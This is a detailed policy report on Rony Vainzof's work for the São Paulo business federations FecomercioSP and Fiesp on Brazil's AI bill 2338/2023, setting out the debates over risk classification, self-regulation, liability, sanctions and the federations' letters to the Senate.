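# Rony Vainzof's advocacy for Fiesp and FecomercioSP on Brazilian AI policy

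## Rony Vainzof, the two federations and Brazil's AI bill

Rony Vainzof is a Brazilian lawyer in São Paulo who specialises in technology, data protection and cybersecurity. He has advised or spoken for two of the state's business federations on how Brazil should regulate artificial intelligence: FecomercioSP, which represents commerce, services and tourism, and Fiesp, which represents industry. Most of that work concerns Bill 2338/2023, a proposed general law on AI. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, had not voted on it by early November 2026.

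### The two federations

In Brazil, unions of firms in one trade join a state federation, and the state federations join a national confederation. FecomercioSP is one of these state federations, a private non-profit affiliated to the national confederation for commerce, the CNC. Its *Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal* (2022), a paper for a Senate expert commission, lists defending the free market among the federation's values and describes influencing legislation as part of its mission. The federation's sector has a stake in AI because shops and distributors use it to restock shelves, set prices, plan deliveries and answer customers.

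Fiesp holds the same place in industry, under the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and works closely with a sister body, Ciesp. When the two took part in a congress on cybersecurity, data protection and AI governance, one Ciesp vice-president represented the presidents of both, according to the news outlet J1 Diário. Fiesp's members are manufacturers and FecomercioSP's are mostly traders and service firms, so a paper from one federation is not evidence of what the other wants.

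### Vainzof's posts

Vainzof signed the 2022 paper as a consultant to FecomercioSP ("Consultor da Fecomercio/SP"), and a footnote specifies that his role was in data protection. In the covering note, he wrote that he had prepared the text at the federation's request and allowed its reproduction only in defence of the federation's interests. Two days later FecomercioSP's superintendent, Antonio Carlos Borges, sent it to the Senate as the federation's own contribution and gave one of its in-house legal advisers as the contact. Vainzof was writing for a client, so the paper does not necessarily reflect his private opinion on every point. He was still a FecomercioSP consultant on 9 September 2025, when he presented slides on copyright to a Chamber committee.

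Sources differ on his title at Fiesp. The 2022 footnote lists him as director of the Department of Defence and Security (Deseg) and coordinator of its working group on cyber defence. An older biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Rony Vainzof, CIPP/E, CIPM, FIP, CDPO/BR*, matches this. In *IA no Cibercime*, a set of slides on AI and cybercrime held by the Senate, Vainzof also called himself a director of Deseg, but gave his working group role as technical director. J1 Diário's report on the congress instead lists him as "diretor adjunto", or deputy director. The outlet may have been more exact than he was, or his rank may have changed between the documents. It is safer to call him "a director in Deseg" than "head of Deseg", which the evidence doesn't establish.

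Neither the slides nor the news report carries a full date. The slides cite the guiding principles of the G7's Hiroshima Process, published at the end of October 2023, and refer to 2026 as a future year. In the news report, Vainzof quotes a 2023 survey. He therefore held some post in Deseg until at least late 2023. It is unclear whether he still holds it at the end of 2026.

In 2024 he was also executive secretary of the Business Forum (Fórum Empresarial), a coordinating role in a group of business associations.

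Vainzof also works in private legal practice. In 2022 he was a partner at Opice Blum, Bruno e Vainzof, a digital-law firm. In August 2023, according to the directory Legal 500, he and Caio César Carvalho Lima left to found VLK Advogados, which practices only digital law. Best Lawyers' *Rony Vainzof* lists VLK as his current firm. The guide Chambers reports that clients from finance, retail and telecoms often retain VLK's team. Retail is a core sector for FecomercioSP, and finance includes credit scoring, which Bill 2338 subjected to heavier duties from the start. The firm's client base therefore overlaps with his policy work, but this does not show that he argued any point on a client's behalf.

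He also coordinated a postgraduate course in digital law at the Escola Paulista de Direito and edited a book on AI, society, the economy and the state, according to the 2022 footnote. At the Fiesp and Ciesp congress, he called AI crucial to competitiveness and cited the 2023 survey, in which 75% of companies favoured more transparency and human involvement in decisions about the use of AI. He praised Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, for giving firms legal certainty. These remarks suggest that he does not oppose regulation as such, and his dispute with Bill 2338 is over its form.

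### From Bill 21/2020 to Bill 2338

Congress's first serious attempt at an AI law was Bill 21/2020, which the Chamber of Deputies passed in 2021. It set out foundations, principles and guidelines but few enforceable duties. While the Chamber was still working on the bill, FecomercioSP sent suggestions to Deputy Luísa Canziani. The federation wanted support for innovation, regulatory sandboxes (controlled test environments) for small firms, ethical standards, and sector-specific rules.

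In 2022 the Senate had a commission of jurists draft a replacement for the Chamber's Bill 21/2020 and two Senate bills on the same subject. The commission received Vainzof's paper in May of that year. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced the jurists' draft in 2023 as Bill 2338. A temporary Senate committee on AI (CTIA) then took up the new bill and the older ones together. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), the agenda for a meeting on 18 June 2024, still lists the Chamber's bill as a companion to Pacheco's.

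Senator Eduardo Gomes was the committee's rapporteur, responsible for writing the text for a vote. A draft of 24 April 2024 began the decisive round of negotiations, which then stalled for months. Gomes presented another version on 28 November. The news outlet Brasil de Fato named Google, Meta and the CNI, Fiesp's national confederation, among those resisting the bill at that point. Organised industry was therefore clearly part of the opposition, whatever Vainzof himself was doing.

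After a deal between the party blocs, the committee approved the bill on a voice vote, and the full Senate passed it under an urgency procedure on 10 December 2024, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. Senators had by then filed close to 200 amendments, and more kept arriving. The official record of the Senado Federal shows that amendments 243 and 244 reached the floor on the day of the vote, along with a request from party leaders for a special debate on the bill.

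### How the bill works

*Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), the bill's original text, shows the basic design most clearly. The Senate later changed many details but kept the idea that duties should grow with risk.

Two kinds of actor carry the duties. A *provider* develops an AI system, or commissions one, in order to market it or use it in a service under its own name. An *operator* uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Before a system reaches the market or enters service, the provider must assess its risk and keep a record of the result. The system then falls into one of three groups:

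- Excessive risk, which the bill bans. Examples are systems that use subliminal techniques to push people into harmful behaviour, and universal social scoring by the state where it is illegitimate or disproportionate.
- High risk, which the bill allows under heavier duties, including an algorithmic impact assessment. The original list has fourteen entries, among them hiring and the management of workers, credit scoring, access to essential services, health care, biometric identification and critical infrastructure.
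- Everything else, for which the general duties of transparency and internal governance still hold.

Police may use remote biometric identification in public spaces only under a specific federal law and with a court's authorisation, and only for certain purposes, such as finding missing people or pursuing crimes with a maximum sentence above two years.

The bill also gives rights to people affected by AI systems. They have the right to know in advance that they are dealing with an automated system and to receive a free explanation of a decision within fifteen days of asking, or up to thirty in complex cases. They can contest a decision and request human review if it has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. The bill waives human review only if it is demonstrably impossible, in which case the operator must provide another effective way to reexamine the decision.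 A human must make the final determination in decisions that are irreversible or could endanger life or physical safety.

If a São Paulo department store offers its own credit card, the software that scores applicants is on the high-risk list. An impact assessment is therefore compulsory, and a customer who is turned down can demand reasons and a review. The software that reorders shirts for the same store is not on the list. Its provider needs a recorded assessment and ordinary governance, and few shoppers will ever have reason to invoke a right against it. Which systems count as high risk, and who can change that classification, therefore matters a great deal to FecomercioSP's members.

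Pacheco's text gave that power to a *competent authority*, a federal body that would also supervise compliance. The authority could overrule a provider and reclassify a single system. It could also add categories to the banned and high-risk lists if at least one of nine criteria applied, such as large-scale use, effects on a vulnerable group or harm that is hard to reverse. Before adding a category, it would have to consult the relevant sector regulator and the public, and carry out a regulatory impact analysis. The criteria are broad. A system that "can negatively affect" the use of a service would meet one of them, and many commercial systems could do that. The 2022 and 2023 papers deal with who should classify systems.

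The Senate's 2024 drafts changed the proposed supervisor to a national system of AI regulation and governance (SIA), which would combine a central authority with existing sector regulators.

### Where the bill stands

The Chamber set up a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, the deputy to whom FecomercioSP had written in 2021. Its work again began with a long round of consultation. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) named Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur and promised panels that would balance different views. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025. Vainzof gave his presentation on copyright near the end of that series.

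The bill then stalled awaiting Ribeiro's report. By May 2026 there was also a federal government bill to create the SIA, and deputies were expected to consider the two together, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026). On 9 June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports his reasons: Ribeiro had not finished the report, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and talks with the Senate were continuing. The talks matter because any change by the deputies sends the bill back to the senators, who could restore their own version.

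The vote was first delayed by a week. In mid-July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that it would wait until after the October elections. Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, in the middle of his own campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October, the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias, described the bill in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. On 9 November, after the elections, Startupi's *Regulação de IA não assusta empresas* (2026) reported that the bill was still under discussion in Congress.

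That last article also argues that the lack of clear rules is making boards and risk committees nervous, especially in banking, health and education. It offers no Brazilian data for this claim, and the executives it quotes work for international companies such as Pearson and Intuit. Still, the point complicates the business case against the bill, because delay spares firms the new duties but leaves them without the legal certainty the federations also ask for.

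### The documents and Vainzof's part in them

Vainzof's connection to the documents varies. For example, business coalitions issued letters on the bill in 2023 and 2024. He held office in the Business Forum in 2024, but that alone does not mean he wrote any of the letters.

| Date | Body | Document and addressee | Vainzof's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | FecomercioSP | Suggestions on Bill 21/2020, to Deputy Luísa Canziani | Not named in the federation's 2022 account of them |
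| 4 May 2022 | FecomercioSP | Paper for the Senate's commission of jurists | Author, as consultant |
| 2023 and 2024 | Business coalitions | Letters on Bill 2338 | Executive secretary of the Business Forum in 2024 |
| Late October 2023 or after | Fiesp | Slides on AI in cybercrime, held by the Senate (Vainzof) | Speaker, as a Deseg director |
| 9 September 2025 | FecomercioSP | Slides on copyright and AI training, to the Chamber's special committee (Vainzof) | Speaker, as consultant |

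## Who should decide which AI systems are high-risk: the papers of 2022 and 2023

FecomercioSP took a position on risk classification before Bill 2338 existed. In his May 2022 paper, Vainzof asked the Senate's jurists to add binding duties to the principles of Bill 21/2020.

### Seven duties for high-risk systems

Vainzof began from the variety of AI. A medical system has to be accurate above all, he wrote, because its errors can injure a patient. A credit-scoring system has more need of explainability, meaning that someone can account for its results, even at some cost in accuracy. He concluded that each sector needs its own priorities, but he did not want a law made only of principles, because that would not secure adequate risk assessments. FecomercioSP therefore proposed seven minimum measures:

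- an analysis of the system's impacts and risks, including those of unintended uses, with steps to reduce them
- management of the data for training, testing and validation, with controls against discriminatory bias
- documentation of how the system works and of the choices behind its design and use
- automatic logs of events during operation
- openness about systems that interact with people
- transparency in interpreting automated decisions and results
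- tests of accuracy, coverage, robustness and cybersecurity

All seven would be mandatory for high-risk systems. For everything else, good market practice would do, perhaps with voluntary quality seals.

Each measure has a close counterpart in the bill that Pacheco introduced a year later. The bill goes further by applying some of the measures, such as controls against bias and openness towards users, to every AI system. It also requires human supervisors who can overrule or stop a high-risk system, which Vainzof's list doesn't include. The overlap doesn't prove that the jurists borrowed from him, because the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which he cites, contains similar duties.

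These duties apply only once someone has classified a system as high-risk. In a short passage in the 2022 paper's section on liability, Vainzof proposed that sector self-regulation bodies write codes of conduct, which could define which activities count as high-risk. Business bodies could thus largely shape the classification that triggered the paper's firm duties. Vainzof also advised against bans on specific applications.

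### How regulated self-regulation works

Vainzof explained the wider scheme on 13 May 2022, when he spoke for FecomercioSP at a hearing of the jurists' commission. The transcript is in Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Together with the federation's papers of 2022 and 2023, it gives this sequence:

1. Congress writes minimum governance duties into law. They set the standard of care for anyone who develops, uses or monitors an AI system.
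2. Self-regulation bodies turn those duties into a code of conduct for each sector.
3. The public authority for the sector may recognise the code. Vainzof's model was European data protection, where a private monitoring body can enforce a code while the authority checks that both the code and the body work.
4. Firms assess their own systems and follow the code.
5. Existing authorities punish firms that fail in their duties. Courts use the codes to judge whether a firm took enough care.

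Recognition is optional at the third step, and neither Vainzof nor the federation explained what weight an unrecognised code would carry. Vainzof named the central bank, the health regulators, the competition authority, the consumer secretariat and the data protection authority (ANPD) as bodies that could supervise AI. Banks and hospitals would have an obvious supervisor on that list, but FecomercioSP's members include shops, which have no regulator of their own. A code for retail pricing software would probably go to the consumer secretariat or the ANPD, which cover the whole economy and have no special knowledge of retail.

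Vainzof also defended *responsive regulation*, in which an authority tries persuasion first and uses heavier measures on firms that don't cooperate. He argued that this costs less and avoids a climate of surveillance and distrust.

Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, a research association, had argued against both ideas minutes earlier. Drawing on work by Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, he said that AI developers have nothing comparable to medicine's professional norms and long history of duties towards patients, so a code of conduct would serve them as a "crutch". He also warned against importing responsive regulation into Brazil, where the civil society groups that should monitor regulators are short of money and corporate lobbying is strong. Vainzof did not answer this objection in his speech. He wanted business, academia and civil society on an advisory council,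 but proposed no seat for consumers or workers in the bodies that would write the codes.

### The ten points and the Fiesp slides

By August 2023 FecomercioSP was facing a bill with fourteen high-risk categories. It responded with a ten-point paper, *Marco Regulatório da IA no Brasil*. The federation's council on the digital economy and innovation drew up the paper with Vainzof's "technical support", so he shares responsibility for the text but was not its sole author.

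The federation's first demand was to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology. It wanted a law closer to the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's principle-based internet law of 2014, than to the more prescriptive LGPD. It argued that the LGPD protects a fundamental right, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that keeps changing.

The federation wanted the statute to set criteria for risk and let the sector that uses a system assess it as the technology matures, taking into account the safeguards available at the time. A firm could face penalties if it assessed the risk wrongly and failed in its duty of care. The wording joins those conditions with "and", so a firm that took due care but made a mistake might not be penalized. Pacheco's bill already allowed penalties for fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessments by providers.

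It is also unclear who "the sector" is. Other passages in the ten points refer to sector regulators, which suggests that a public body would make the final decision. But the threat to punish whoever develops or applies the system makes sense only if firms assess the systems themselves. The federation's text could mean that a central bank classifies lending software or that each lender classifies its own, which are very different arrangements.

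Vainzof took much of this to the Senate as a Fiesp director. His slides on AI and cybercrime, which date from late October 2023 or later, do not name a hearing. Five of his seven suggestions repeat or condense FecomercioSP's points. The other two are a national AI plan, with funding for research and training, and digital sovereignty, with international cooperation agreements. Little in the list is specific to cybercrime.

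In the slides, Vainzof wrote that the law should not fix risk "taxativamente" (in a closed list) and that the sector should assess it using legal criteria. This is milder than the ten points, because it would let the statute list examples. He also left out the sentence about punishing wrong assessments and reduced regulated self-regulation to a bracketed mention of self-regulation and co-regulation.

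### Did the position move?

There is a good case that the federation changed its position between 2022 and 2023. In 2022 it told the jurists that principles were not enough and asked for seven duties in the law itself. In 2023 it dropped the seven duties and asked for a principle-based law and "soft law", meaning guidance without binding force. Vainzof drew on the European proposal for the scale of risks in his 2022 paper, while the examples of agile governance in the ten points were the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and Singapore.

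On the opposite reading, the federation's view of who should classify AI systems stayed the same, and it only stated that view more forcefully in 2023. The 2022 paper already allowed industry codes to define which activities are high-risk, and at the hearing Vainzof called for a sector-by-sector, case-by-case approach to risk. The passage on regulated self-regulation in the ten points repeats his speech almost word for word, including its call for minimum governance duties.

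The second reading is more convincing on classification, where the two papers are compatible. It is less convincing on the duties, because a federation that still wanted seven binding measures for high-risk systems had every reason to list them again. Much of this difference is probably because the federation was asking senators to strengthen a weak bill in 2022 and to loosen a strict one in 2023. It could have wanted the same middle position both times, but the ten points no longer set out what firms would have to do under it.

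### The case for categories in the statute

Also in August 2023, the policy laboratory LAPIN wrote a technical note for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 digital-rights groups. In it, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) argued that some uses of AI create risks that are hard to avoid, reduce or compensate for. They wanted the statute to ban facial recognition for public security, predictive policing, emotion recognition, lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring, and to let the authority add further bans. They thought classifying such uses as high-risk was too lenient because it would amount to permitting them.

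The note's evidence is strongest on policing. It cites trials of facial recognition by police in Wales. In one trial, more than nine in ten of almost 2,500 alerts pointed to innocent people. A later penalty for a bad risk assessment does little for someone the police have already arrested by mistake. The note has much less on commerce. It mentions discrimination in lending only briefly, though its proposed redraft keeps credit scoring on the high-risk list.

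Both sides cited Compas, an American system that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. At the hearing, Vainzof cited its potential bias against Black people to show that governance requirements could help, while Azevedo and colleagues cited it as a reason to ban such systems. They disagree about whether safeguards can make such a system acceptable, and a law that leaves this question to each sector postpones the answer until police forces are already using the technology.

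Raquel Lima Saraiva represented IP.rec, a research institute in Recife that belongs to the coalition, on Vainzof's panel. Her remarks are sometimes better evidence for binding duties than for a fixed list of high-risk systems. She criticized Bill 21/2020, asking what a supervisor would supervise if the law contained no obligations or sanctions, but she did not call for risk categories in the statute. She and Vainzof agreed in May 2022 that principles alone were not enough, and her objection applies more strongly to the soft law that FecomercioSP requested a year later.

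Andriei Gutierrez, who spoke at the same hearing for the digital-commerce association camara-e.net, opposed a European-style annex of risky uses. He wanted the law to name the interests at stake, such as life, fundamental rights and the environment. A committee of government bodies would define levels of risk, and regulators would apply them in context. He argued that risk depends on safeguards as well as on the type of use, and Senado Federal records his example of a passenger aircraft. He said that flying is largely automated and extremely dangerous if it goes wrong, but society accepts it because two pilots supervise the system.

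Pacheco's original bill was open to that criticism because it let the authority add categories to the high-risk list but gave it no express power to remove them. Even if safeguards improved, a use could not come off the list without a new law. But the aircraft example does not fully support Gutierrez's position either. He wanted risk regulation to work *ex post*, after a system is in use, whereas an airline must have its pilots in the cockpit before take-off.

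Vainzof's own examples raise a similar problem. He told the jurists that an Italian authority had fined a food-delivery app 2.5 million euros over its automated treatment of couriers, and that a Hungarian authority had punished a bank for using AI to read customers' emotions from their voices. Europe had no AI law at the time, so both cases support the federation's claim that existing rules already apply to AI, but the authorities acted after the systems had been used on couriers and customers.

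### Credit scoring under three texts

Credit scoring, Vainzof's own example from 2022, shows what the dispute means in practice.

Pacheco's original bill listed credit scoring as high-risk, so Congress would classify the software before any lender brought it to market, and the provider's assessment could not take it off the list. The bill required the provider to share its preliminary and impact assessments with the authority, take measures to make the results explainable and prepare technical documentation before launch. Vainzof had said that explainability was what credit scoring needed most, so in this case the bill included much of what he had asked for in 2022.

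Under the ten points, the statute would not list credit scoring as a high-risk use. The financial sector would assess it against general criteria, though "the sector" could mean the central bank or lenders and their codes. FecomercioSP set no deadline for this assessment, so a lender could launch a system before anyone outside the firm had classified it. If the scores proved discriminatory, the ANPD could act under the LGPD, and the federation also pointed to the consumer code and the law on positive credit records. But discrimination would be hard to detect, because rejected customers see only their own refusals, and finding a pattern across thousands of applicants requires access to the lender's data.

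The text that the Senate approved in December 2024 no longer lists credit scoring as high-risk. The evidence is that Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which is on the other side of the debate, asked deputies to put it back on the list in *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for the Chamber's special committee. The coalition argued that discriminatory scores can cut people off from credit and so from other rights, and referred to studies of the problem without naming any. It also wanted to restore the systems that large platforms use to recommend and distribute content.

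Credit scoring could still return to the high-risk list without a new law, because the Senate text, like the original bill, allows updates after public consultation and an impact analysis. Sector agencies, such as the central bank for banks, would handle the technical side in their own markets, and affected industries could comment. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, argued for this kind of arrangement in finance, noting that both American and European approaches to AI leave a role for financial regulators.

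The Senate gave the federations part of what they wanted on classification. The statute still defines high-risk systems, which FecomercioSP had opposed. But existing agencies keep the main regulatory role, Brasil de Fato reported, and the central authority covers activities that have no regulator. The level of risk can also vary with context. In the outlet's example, facial recognition may be low-risk for unlocking a phone and high-risk for mass surveillance. These changes resemble what Vainzof and the federation had requested, but other business groups were pressing for similar things, and the documents don't show whose arguments persuaded the senators.

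The Senate also made the preliminary assessment voluntary. Pacheco's bill required one for every system. Under the approved text, a firm "may" carry one out, and doing so counts as good practice that can earn some benefits. This spares firms paperwork, but it fits poorly with the ten points, which relied on firms to assess risk properly and on authorities to punish them when they did not. A firm could skip the assessment, leaving authorities no wrong assessment to punish. Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked the Chamber to make the assessment compulsory again, with simpler rules or exemptions for small firms and startups. It argued that this would not hold back innovation, since the bill already exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

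## The business coalition letters of 2023 and 2024 and the replies to them

FecomercioSP also joined two business coalitions that wrote to the Senate AI committee about Bill 2338, one in November 2023 and the other in May 2024. The first letter does not name Vainzof, but he signed the second on behalf of all 24 of its associations. Fiesp is not listed in either coalition.

### The argument for waiting

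The *Carta aberta da Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial* went to the Senate on 7 November 2023. Its heading lists FecomercioSP alongside other associations, mostly from software, internet and digital commerce. The coalition thought the bill was moving too fast. The jurists had delivered their draft in December 2022, a month after generative AI reached the Brazilian public, and other countries were still writing their rules.

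The coalition asked senators to wait for the end of the G7's Hiroshima Process and for two standards from ISO, the international standards body: 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, and 42005, on assessing its impact. It also stressed that the European Union was still negotiating the law that had inspired the bill. Its other requests included more time for the committee, a regulatory impact analysis and a fresh look at Bill 21/2020.

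Most of these reasons no longer applied after December 2023, when the G7 leaders endorsed their framework, ISO published 42001 and the European negotiators reached a deal. But ISO did not publish 42005 until May 2025, so the Senate could not have granted the whole request and still voted in December 2024.

The argument about Europe then changed. On 25 June 2024, the digital-commerce association camara-e.net, which joined both coalitions, replied to questions from the news site Aos Fatos. Its *Nota da Câmara Brasileira da Economia Digital* (2024) objected that nobody had tested the European law in practice, so its effects were unknown. This is a fair point about compliance costs, which firms can only estimate until regulators start enforcing a law. But camara-e.net spoke of long-term effects without saying how many years of evidence would be enough, whereas in 2023 the coalition could name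 the events it was waiting for.

camara-e.net also called the bill harsher than the European law and said it would ban generative AI products, though it cited no clause. It may have meant the April 2024 draft's ban on systems that make it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, which on a literal reading could cover any image generator. The text the Senate approved bans only systems with that purpose, as quoted by CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academia and civil society that steers the internet in Brazil.

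In contrast, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five allied digital-rights groups complained on 9 May that the April draft gave Brazilians fewer guarantees than Europeans because it had dropped the fixed list of high-risk systems. Both complaints could be justified, because a draft can be stricter than European law in some chapters and looser in others.

In a joint note from the Centrais Sindicais, eight trade union confederations had already argued against delay. The note is undated but was written before the European Parliament voted on its AI law. The unions considered regulation urgent because AI systems were spreading without control. They accepted that some of the bill's tools might fail but thought this would only become clear once the tools were in use, so they wanted Congress to pass the law and keep reviewing it.

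### Twenty-four associations and five objections

Vainzof signed the *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024) on 3 May 2024 as executive secretary of the Fórum Empresarial (Business Forum). Senator Gomes's draft was nine days old, and the committee hoped to vote that month. The 24 associations behind the letter included FecomercioSP and groups representing shopping centres, payment firms, private universities, pension funds, electronics makers and start-ups. Many, but not all, belonged to the Forum. The letter does not name its drafter, but its call for minimum governance duties that would define a firm's duty of care closely follows Vainzof's 2022 speech, which suggests that he contributed to the text.

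The letter is milder than the one from 2023. It accepts that AI could concentrate power, amplify discrimination and spread disinformation. It also credits the draft with "considerable advances": a bigger role for sector regulators, more flexible criteria for high-risk systems, seals and certificates, self-regulation, and regulatory sandboxes. It then raises five objections:

- The draft would place one central authority above the other regulators in the SIA.
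- It would create a new liability regime, although existing law already covers harm from AI.
- Its new rights would apply to every system with an AI component and could cause mass lawsuits.
- Its new penalties would punish firms twice for the same conduct.
- Its assessments and other governance duties would be too dense, complex and costly.

The associations asked for a longer consultation because, by their count, the bill had grown from about 40 articles to 70, and much of the new material had not been debated. The Senate had not rushed the subject as a whole, since the engineers' union SEESP counted twelve public hearings in the committee in its *Nota Legislativa relacionada ao PL 2338/2023*. But those hearings dealt with an earlier text, so the request was reasonable for the new chapters.

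Gomes replied on 11 June at a debate on the Senate floor, to which Vainzof had been invited as FecomercioSP's consultant. According to Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024), Gomes agreed that the text needed adjustments but saw no reason to stop everything while senators made them. He said the bill could improve at each stage, in committee, on the floor and in the Chamber.

### Fiesp's event of August 2024

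On 5 August 2024, Fiesp held its own event on the bill. The software association ABES, which had joined both coalitions, published an account of the event. Flávio Unes, the director of Fiesp's legal department, moderated the first panel. The speakers included Laura Schertel Mendes of the University of Brasília, João Brant from the federal government, Roberta Buso of the banking federation Febraban and Andriei Gutierrez, by then a vice-president of ABES.

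Gutierrez repeated two of the May letter's objections. He warned that a chapter on individual rights would move disputes from regulators to the courts, and that preliminary assessments and transparency duties would burden small firms even when their systems posed little risk. Fiesp's president, Josué Gomes da Silva, spoke about productivity and said people should not see AI as a threat.

ABES's account does not mention Vainzof or report a Fiesp position on any of the five objections. It attributes the criticism of the bill to Gutierrez, who was speaking for another association. Fiesp's counterpart in Minas Gerais, FIEMG (2025), later published a full study of the bill with a chapter on civil liability. Fiesp does not appear to have published anything comparable, so the letters are poor evidence of what it wanted.

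### Who would be in charge

The associations feared conflicts between the SIA's central authority and the existing agencies. They wanted the SIA to be a collegiate body in which no agency outranked another, and they asked the Senate to delete the articles on the authority's powers.

A collegiate body still needs a way to settle disagreements, for example if the central bank approved a lending system and the ANPD objected to it. The letter addresses such conflicts only for personal data, where it accepts that the LGPD already gives the ANPD the last word. Since most AI that deals with consumers uses personal data, this exception would leave the ANPD with a great deal of power.

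Critics thought the draft was too vague about the authority. Idec (2024), a consumer association, wrote on 8 May that failing to name the authority or define its powers would create legal uncertainty, the same harm that the business groups feared from a strong one. The union confederations thought the LGPD had shown that a data law depends on an authority that exists and works, and they regretted that Bill 2338 left the government to create one.

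The business side had some independent support. Dora Kaufman, an AI specialist who spoke at the June debate, saw no need for a separate authority and suggested a secretariat rotating among the SIA's members. Marcos Antônio da Silva Costa, a federal prosecutor, wanted a national authority but warned that firms could face double regulation unless the law explained how the agencies would coordinate.

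The Senate took a position between these. Gomes chose decentralised regulation to reduce bureaucracy, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação*. The sector agencies keep the main role, and the ANPD coordinates the SIA. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that the system also includes self-regulation bodies.

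### Liability: who pays when AI causes harm

The dispute over liability turns on what a victim has to prove. The law can set the burden at three levels:

- **Fault-based liability:** The victim must prove the harm, its cause and the defendant's carelessness or intent.
- **Presumed fault:** The law assumes that the defendant was at fault, and the defendant escapes liability by proving otherwise.
- **Strict liability:** The victim must prove the harm and its cause, but the defendant's care is no defence. Under Brazil's consumer code, the product or service must also be defective, meaning less safe than people can expect.

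The April draft applied strict liability to high-risk systems and a presumption of fault to the rest. The associations objected that Brazil already had strict liability in the consumer code and, for risky activities, in the Civil Code. They argued that a new regime would discourage investment or turn risk into a cost of production.

Vainzof's 2022 paper for FecomercioSP had rejected strict liability for AI, whereas the 2024 argument was that Congress didn't need to act because existing law already included strict liability. The two positions are compatible if he meant in 2022 only that AI should have no strict liability rule of its own, but the reasoning still changed a good deal.

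The 2024 argument is strong in consumer cases. If a bank's software wrongly blocks a customer's account, the consumer code already makes the bank strictly liable for a defective service. The new regime might have weakened this protection. Idec pointed out that the draft reserved strict liability for high-risk systems, whereas the consumer code applies it to any consumer relationship. The draft also made each company liable only for its own part in the damage, while the consumer code lets the victim claim the full amount from any company in the supply chain and leaves the companies to divide it among themselves.

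The argument is weaker for people who are not consumers. For example, a job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software must, under existing law, either prove fault or persuade a judge that automated screening is a risky activity under the Civil Code. The April draft would have settled that question in the applicant's favour if the law classed hiring as high-risk. The letter cites the Civil Code's rule on risk but does not accept that AI generally falls under it.

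Idec relied on the same two codes to reach the opposite conclusion. It wanted strict and joint liability for all AI, because victims rarely know how a system works and cannot easily show where it went wrong. Idec argued that shifting the burden of proof was not enough, because courts would still have to identify faults in an opaque system. It also noted that the Constitution already makes public bodies strictly liable, so a weaker rule for the state's AI would be unconstitutional.

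The two sides also disagree about the purpose of liability. The associations complained that firms would have to build risk into their costs. Idec wanted them to, because a firm that pays for the damage has a reason to check its product. The letter proposed instead that judges use governance codes to decide what level of care to expect. This matters mainly where liability depends on fault, since under strict liability even a careful firm pays. The associations therefore had more to gain from keeping fault-based liability wherever it survived than their appeal to existing strict liability suggests.

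They seem to have mostly won this point. At the June debate, Marcelo Almeida of ABES thanked Gomes for listening to the industry's criticism and leaving liability to existing laws.

### Would new rights bring mass lawsuits?

The associations expected almost every Brazilian organisation to have AI in its management systems soon. They argued that if each of those systems gave rise to new rights for people, lawsuits would reach an unprecedented scale and judges would end up assessing AI instead of better-qualified regulators.

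The letter gives no estimate of how many lawsuits there would be. The LGPD already lets people ask for a review of automated decisions, so it offered an obvious comparison, but the associations cited no figures on lawsuits under it. They were also inconsistent about the courts, since their section on liability relies on judges to decide whether a firm took enough care, while their section on rights treats judges' involvement as a danger.

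The risk is still plausible, and Kaufman also warned of a flood of cases if the rights stayed as vague as they were in June. She proposed defining and standardising them, which would deal with the uncertain wording without taking the rights away.

Idec thought the April draft gave people too little protection. It objected that the draft had deleted the original bill's section on discrimination, and it wanted a right to an explanation for every system, whatever its risk. Its best evidence was a study of credit scores from the credit bureau Serasa Experian, which found that using the first three digits of a postcode produced an 83% correlation with where non-white people lived. The finding shows how a criterion that looks neutral can track race, though it does not prove that any particular applicant lost a loan because of race.

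The text approved by the Senate narrows the reach of the new rights. According to CGI.br, only a few simple duties apply to a system that is not high-risk, generative or general-purpose: people must know that they are dealing with AI, and the system must respect data protection and not discriminate. CGI.br notes that other laws already contain these rights. The letter's complaint about "absolutely all" systems is therefore much weaker against the Senate's version.

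### Would new sanctions punish firms twice?

The letter argues that the consumer code, the LGPD and the internet law already let authorities punish misuse of AI, so any new penalties would amount to *bis in idem*, or punishing the same act twice. It gives the example of discrimination, which the LGPD forbids and the ANPD can already punish.

That example is sound, because a lender whose software used personal data to discriminate could break both the LGPD and an AI law through the same conduct. But the letter's "any" is too broad. A water company might use a high-risk system to control its network without processing personal data. If it skipped a compulsory algorithmic impact assessment, it would break only the AI law, and without a penalty in that law the duty might have no effect. Costa's warning about double regulation suggests a narrower solution, in which agencies agree on who acts when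 their powers overlap.

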